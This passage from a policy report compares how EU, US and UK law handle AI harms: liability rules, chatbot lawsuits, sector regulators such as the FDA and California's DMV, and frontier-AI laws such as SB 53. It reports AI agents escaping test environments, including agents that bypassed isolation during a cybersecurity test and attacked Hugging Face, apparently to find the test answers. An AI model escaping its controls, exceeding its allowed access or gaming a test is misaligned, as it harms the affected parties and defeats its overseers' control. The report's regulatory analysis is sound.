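For frontier developers, the change in supervision may matter more. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office now supervises that system, with some exceptions for specialised sectors. The developer of a popular chatbot will therefore deal mostly with one market surveillance authority instead of national authorities in 27 member states.

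### How far the standards have got

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the AI standards. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government quality portal, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which won't help a provider show that its system is safe.

Of the standards companies will need, the furthest along is EN 18286 on quality management, which covers the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems compliant. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 2026 and its entry into force to October. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only if its reference is published in the Official Journal. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry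 from the summer, still listed it as "Not Harmonized" under the Act.

The standard on managing AI risks is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), didn't go to national members for comment until May. Some manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow approved standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, those standards must cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system, so a quality management standard alone isn't enough.

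To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to let some drafts skip the final vote, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the committee publishes it and deals with their comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version of a standard may therefore contain flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

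### Defect, disclosure and causation in EU liability law

Safety rules are meant to prevent injuries, and liability law decides who pays when they happen anyway. The EU's main liability instrument is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly includes software, except free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

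An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective, which matters in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

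The evidence is usually on the manufacturer's computers. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
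- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

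European courts had already been moving this way. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker could be defective because its product group had an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. This reasoning could suit AI well because all users of a model version share the same underlying software. Tests showing that the software often gives dangerous answers would therefore be evidence about the product each of them used.

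One defence available to manufacturers is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. A frontier developer might argue this about behaviour that no known test would have revealed, but it would have to show that the knowledge did not exist anywhere, not just that its own staff lacked it. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can therefore rarely use that argument.

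The new rules will take effect unevenly. Member states must write them into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and Reed Smith found no public progress in five others, including Spain. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

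#### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover fault-based claims. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

The withdrawal matters for harms that the product directive doesn't cover. If a biased system rejects a woman for a job, she suffers no physical injury or property loss. She would have to rely on national discrimination or negligence law, and in a negligence claim she wouldn't get the help with evidence that the proposal offered.

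### *Garcia* and the American lawsuits

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it developed around physical goods. Courts have usually been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products, so a reader harmed by following a book's advice can rarely sue the publisher for a product defect.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how this applies to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the company and Google, alleging that the app was designed to pass itself off as a real person, and even a lover. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI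 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a language model, because its design appears almost entirely in the words it produces. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but the tone of a reply could be either, since the developer trained the model to produce replies of that kind.

The claim against Google also went ahead, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google and that building it required Google's computing services. If other courts agree, a frontier developer could be liable for harm from an app that another company built on its model. The EU directive contains a similar rule for defective components.

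The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. The judge was not ready to decide that a model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that such rulings might give plaintiffs false hope, or that the lawsuits might destroy the AI industry.

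Neither has happened so far. *Garcia* was a preliminary ruling in which the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Lawyers have nevertheless treated the ruling as important. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as extending to AI an approach courts had developed for social media, examining how each function is designed instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

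*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, and that many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose clients include the family of a 15-year-old who died, filed three of them.

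In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the EU, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim would still have to show that the chatbot was defective.

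Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could bring claims. Courts would still have to decide what makes an AI system defective, and a statute cannot remove the constitutional argument about speech.

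### One death under two legal systems

In October 2026 the parents of a young woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Suppose the same thing happened in 2027 with a chatbot released that year, to a user in Lithuania, which has already adopted the new EU rules.

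| Question | Lithuania | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Yes, because software is | Unsettled, so the parents must tie the death to the design |
| When must the parents sue? | Within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally within ten years of release | Generally within two years |
| How do they get evidence? | They make the claim plausible, then the court orders disclosure | Through pre-trial discovery, which is broad |
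| Who proves the defect? | The parents, unless a presumption applies | The parents, though under one test the developer must justify its design |
| Who proves causation? | The parents, unless a presumption applies | The parents |
| What can the developer argue? | The defect was undiscoverable, or the user was partly at fault | The output is protected speech, or the user was partly at fault |

In Lithuania the parents would first submit the conversation and perhaps a neurologist's opinion that the schedule was dangerous. That should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the developer to disclose its tests on questions about medication. If the tests showed that the chatbot often produced unsafe schedules, the parents would have good evidence of a defect. A fatal seizure is a typical result of stopping the drug too fast, so the court could then presume that the defect caused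 the daughter's death. The developer would have to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that she had stopped taking the drug before she asked the chatbot.

Claimants could not easily use the presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. A general chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system for this purpose if its developer has clearly excluded medical uses. Even if it were a medical device, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until August 2028. Postponing those duties has therefore postponed one of the easier ways to prove a defect.

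The developer's best argument might be that information caused the harm, not the software. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though a reader had been injured by following its bad health advice about a grated horseradish remedy. The recitals of the new directive also state that information is not a product. The parents could answer that a newspaper doesn't write a schedule for one reader's prescription, and that the developer chose how its chatbot responds to such requests. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

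In California, the parents face a similar dispute before trial, when the developer can ask the judge to dismiss the product claims. The parents would then have to describe a design flaw, such as the chatbot's failure to refuse or to send the user to a doctor. If the claims survive and the parents prove that the design caused the death, one of California's tests for a design defect requires the developer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents can also claim negligence, which doesn't require the chatbot to be a product at all. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

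The Lithuanian parents can therefore be more certain that the law covers software, while the Californian parents have stronger tools for obtaining documents. Neither family could be sure of winning, because the outcome in both places would depend on how the court distinguishes bad advice from bad design.

### Losses too large or too widely spread

Product liability is designed to compensate identifiable people for provable injuries. The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover damage to factories, the loss of business data or purely financial losses. If a faulty AI agent shut down a port for a week, the shipping companies would need another legal basis for their claims, such as a contract.

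Some harms are spread so thinly that no one has a good reason to sue. If a chatbot's bad advice cost ten million users €20 each, the total would be €200 million, but no single user would hire a lawyer over €20. A group action can help, although each member would still need to have suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers. American state attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf without waiting for an individual victim to do so. Harms such as weaker public trust in genuine recordings are even harder to bring to court, because no one can show how much of the loss is theirs or which company's system caused it.

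Liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster could cause more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a €500 billion disaster. The expected damage is €500 million a year, but the company can pay at most €50 billion, so its own expected cost is €50 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for €200 million a year would benefit society but lose money for the shareholders. Compensation also comes only after the disaster, and might arrive too late to help the victims.

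The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without public money. It does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. The directive excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international conventions. Those conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable and require it to maintain insurance or other financial security, much as the Price-Anderson Act does in the United States.

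## Frontier AI under the regulators of each sector

The regulators of medicine, transport and finance could each oversee frontier AI in their own field, using powers they already have. This would not require a new statute or a decision about whether a chatbot is a product. Britain has preferred this approach since 2023, and American agencies apply it to medical software and driverless cars.

Supporters of regulation by sector argue that the harm an AI model does depends on how it is used. An invented fact does much more damage in a prescription than in a pub quiz, so they would regulate prescribing rather than the model. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI a general-purpose technology and argued for regulating the vast majority of systems "at the point of use". Supporters also think sector regulators have the relevant expertise.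 A medical regulator knows how doctors read scans and what happens when they miss a stroke, whereas a new AI agency would have to hire or borrow that knowledge. And a bank that turns down a loan must already obey lending, data protection and discrimination law, so an AI statute could make it document the same decision twice. EU legislators accepted a version of this last argument in 2026, when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk procedure.

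### How the FDA clears AI devices and their updates

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are equivalent to an earlier device. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans runs it on scans with known diagnoses and reports how many strokes it catches and how many false alarms it raises. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

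This process suits updates less well, because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, and AI developers want to retrain their software often. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. The stroke company's plan might let it retrain on images from new scanners, provided the software still caught at least 90 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company could then release the update without a new submission. Teaching the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan.

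All this depends on the device having one job that the company can test. A general-purpose chatbot has no single job, and its developer usually states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA judges intended use largely from a company's own claims, so it has generally not regulated these chatbots, even though many people ask them about symptoms. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, said in January 2026 that the agency did not intend to police tools that simply provide information, as ChatGPT does. The agency has examined products sold as therapy more closely. Its advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, when it had not yet authorised any such device.

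A company that sold patients an app for tapering off epilepsy drugs would almost certainly need FDA clearance. Yet the same patients can ask a general chatbot for a tapering schedule, as the parents in the California lawsuit allege their daughter did, and the FDA will not have reviewed how it answers.

### Waymo's ban from California's freeways

California regulations bar a manufacturer from deploying a driverless car on a public road until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves its permit application. New rules in 2026 added stricter safety criteria, broader data reporting and more enforcement tools, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

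On 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem.

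According to KQED's dates, both incidents happened in the same week as the order, so the department seems to have acted within days, although it announced the ban only on 17 November. After similar incidents on 18 May, it had already imposed restrictions, and Waymo had taken corrective action, including a recall of nearly 4,000 cars in June. Those measures did not stop the cars from driving into construction zones, and the department banned them from freeways only after almost six months and another set of incidents.

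*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo told Newsweek the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo's own analyses have also found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers do. The order can still be reasonable, because Waymo had offered freeway rides in only some of its 15 metropolitan areas. Most of its driving was therefore probably on ordinary streets, and an average over all driving is weak evidence of how a car will behave around road workers at freeway speed. The department could restrict the one kind of driving that worried it and leave the city service running.

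The order is good evidence for the sectoral approach. The department didn't need to understand how Waymo had trained its software, because it could see what the cars did, knew who operated them and had a permit to restrict. But its powers end at the state line. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but voluntarily, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Within California, the California Public Utilities Commission also regulates Waymo. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's passenger safety plan in August, after the DMV had approved a larger service area and a new vehicle.

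### Britain's approach since 2023

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. It gave them no new powers and created no AI regulator, but ministers planned a central team to watch for risks that cut across sectors.

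Labour's 2024 election manifesto went further and promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. Ministers have not introduced one in the nearly two and a half years since.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, spread responsibility for technology across several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Pressure for a law grew that autumn, after reports that AI agents from American labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and gave as one reason that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain (Breese,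 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is much weaker than a ban. British copyright law also may not apply to training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A copyright case is about whether the owners gave permission, so a court could settle it without considering whether the model was dangerous.

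Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to go further. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called existing law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to inspect a model or halt its release.

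The government nevertheless hardened its position against a dedicated AI law. In October, Narayan had promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). By early December, ministers wanted an international agreement on safeguards before any dedicated British law, and planned to seek one through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law and said that Britain relied on oversight by sector (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

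### One model in a hospital, a bank and a software firm

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model, uses it in-house for three months to write code and run experiments, and then sells access to it in Britain. A medical company builds a scan-reading tool on the model, a bank uses the model to assess loan applications, and a software firm uses it to write a payroll program.

| Stage or use | Who examines it in Britain | What they examine |
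|---|---|---|
| Training | No sector regulator | Nothing |
| Three months of in-house use | No sector regulator | Nothing |
| Reading scans | The medicines and medical devices regulator | Whether the tool is safe and works as claimed |
| Assessing loans | The Financial Conduct Authority | Whether the bank lends responsibly and treats customers fairly |
| Writing payroll code | No specialist regulator | Personal data only, by the data protection regulator |
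| A criminal's cyberattack | The police, afterwards | The criminal's conduct |
| Advice on growing a pathogen | No sector regulator | Nothing, though safety inspectors oversee laboratories that handle dangerous ones |

Suppose the developer releases an update that makes the model more confident when it is wrong. The medical company would probably notice first, because it has to test its tool. The bank might not find out until borrowers defaulted a year later, and the software firm would see only more bugs. If the regulators heard about this, each would see a problem at one company. The medical regulator could take the scanning tool off the market and the financial regulator could restrict the bank, but neither could order the developer to withdraw the update.

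Financial regulators come closest to supervising the developer. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators oversee the services it provides to banks. They would mainly check whether those services could withstand a failure or an attack, and would have little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone design a virus.

Contracts can widen the gap. The human rights committee found that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. The medical company in this example could be held liable for errors in a model that it didn't train and can't inspect.

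The first two rows of the table matter most for frontier AI, because a model can be stolen or escape from a test before it has a customer in any sector. The business committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and it lists training, internal use and containment among its ten gaps. Regulation at the "point of use" suits a scan-reading tool, which does no harm until someone uses it on a patient. It is a poor fit for an experimental agent with internet access, which can do harm while the developer is still testing it. Even if that testing counts as a use, no sector regulator is responsible for it.

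Cyberattacks and biological misuse fall between sectors for a different reason. The developer isn't selling a hacking service or a pathogen, the person misusing the model has no licence that a regulator could revoke, and the victims may be in any sector or in none.

### Coordination, testing and the access problem

Defenders of the sectoral approach reply that a central body can coordinate the regulators. The human rights committee had complained that no single body did this. Britain now has an AI Taskforce, chaired by the scientist Patrick Vallance, which reports to the prime minister. Such a body might notice that the hospital tool and the bank used the same faulty model and could warn every regulator at once. But coordination only pools the powers that regulators already have, and none of them has power over how a developer trains a model.

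The government is also considering extending an existing regime. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, protects services such as hospitals and water supplies. The minister told Parliament that the government was looking at how those services could report near misses and guard against a loss of control over AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). These changes would help potential victims defend themselves, but their reach would be limited because ministers deliberately confined the bill to services whose failure could threaten lives (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*).

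Government testing answers more of the objection. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. They can test for hacking skills whichever sector a hacker might attack. The institute found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, Narayan said the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

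The institute can test a model early only if the developer agrees. Narayan described weeks of work with the labs and the US government "to retain access", which suggests that Britain could have lost it. The business committee also noted that the institute is not a regulator and can't make a company act if they disagree about a risk. If the institute's scientists had judged Gemini 4 Argon too dangerous, Google could still have released it. California's DMV, by contrast, could issue an order based on its own finding about Waymo.

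Reynolds opposes giving the institute's tests legal force. He argued that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it regulated alone, and Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could also lose its early access if a new regulator were created. The worry has some basis, since Apple and Meta both held back AI features from the EU in 2024 and blamed its rules. Yet the leading American developers still sell their models in the EU under the AI Act. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving, but a duty to allow a few weeks of testing would also cost much less than complying with the whole AI Act.

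Britain's existing regulators do not need this kind of bargaining when the hazard is in Britain. The Health and Safety Executive can send an inspector to a British fusion plant but not to a training run in California. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms could require developers to provide evidence about a model's training and internal use before selling it to British customers, but any accident during development would already have happened by then.

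## Laws written for frontier AI developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to assess the risks of models they use only in-house. Britain's regulators cannot reach this stage of development, but California can because several of the leading developers are based there. New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models are also bespoke regimes that put duties on the company that develops a powerful model, whatever its customers do with it. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the think tank AEI.

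| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Safety plan | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, under the Code of Practice |
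| Risk assessment | Summary published with each new model, plus regular summaries to the state on in-house use | Summary published with each new model | Report to the AI Office on each model, under the Code |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Whistleblowers | New protection for safety staff | No new protection | EU whistleblower directive |
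| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Permission to train or release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### A safety plan that the developer writes

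SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the new bill as "very light-touch".

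The law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

1. publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
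2. publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from in-house use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
4. report critical safety incidents.

The assessments concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

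Legislators listed the topics a framework must cover but set almost no standards for them. For example, a developer has to describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but could perhaps comply by explaining that it seldom uses any. Once published, the framework is binding, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises outside tests before every release risks a fine if it skips one, and could mostly avoid that risk by promising only to consider them. Publication weakens this incentive to some extent, because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks, and the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

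Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection, since it gives no official the power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

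The whistleblower rules have a similar weakness, because they cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The protection for these "covered employees" is strong. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed the protection. A marketing manager who learns of a danger would have to rely on an older state law, which protects any employee who reports a legal violation but may not help if the danger breaks no law.

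Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The fines for large developers are small, at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

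### Would California have heard about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the agents accessed five customer datasets. They had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test answers.

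This was a striking loss of control, but SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Someone obtains or alters a model's weights** (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results. Nobody was hurt.
- **A catastrophic risk causes harm.** The known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.
- **A developer loses control of a model**, and death or injury results. The first half fits, but again nobody was hurt.
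- **A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring**, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The fourth could apply if the agents used deception to escape. But the law excludes behaviour within an evaluation designed to elicit it, so lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skill was designed to elicit an escape. The deadline would also have given California little early warning, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

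California has responded with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General (2026), *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

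The older laws carry lower fines, at $2,500 per violation, but unlike SB 53, they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful practices. Private groups can also sue under the unfair competition law. In November, four non-profits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for court orders instead of money (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

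It is hard to tell how well SB 53 is working, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

### New York's office and the European Code

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a safety standard that SB 53 lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the rest close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies whose products change often.

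The EU's chapter is more demanding because it requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it (including with simulated attacks), mitigate the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training ends.

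The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A signatory must examine at least four risks for each model with systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory defines tiers of risk in advance, tests the model, usually with some independent evaluators, and decides whether the result falls in an acceptable tier. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office.

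Developers choose their own tiers, much as Californian developers write their own frameworks. But in the EU the duty to mitigate comes from the Act itself, so the AI Office can object that a tier is too lenient even if the company has fully followed its plan. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers have been in force for only four months, too short a time for much of an enforcement record, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

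A signatory would probably have had to report something like the Hugging Face attack, because the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the chapter applies to models that a provider places on the EU market, and a developer could argue that an experimental version was never placed there. California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers in-house use. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, but it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

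### Proposals for permission before training or release

An aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of plane. It has to show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. One standard requires that everyone in a full cabin can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A reactor developer needs permission even before building the plant. A regulator could require AI developers to get permission before training a model, before releasing one, or both.

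Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced two years later, would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system or face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the bill sets no pass mark for the tests. It would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

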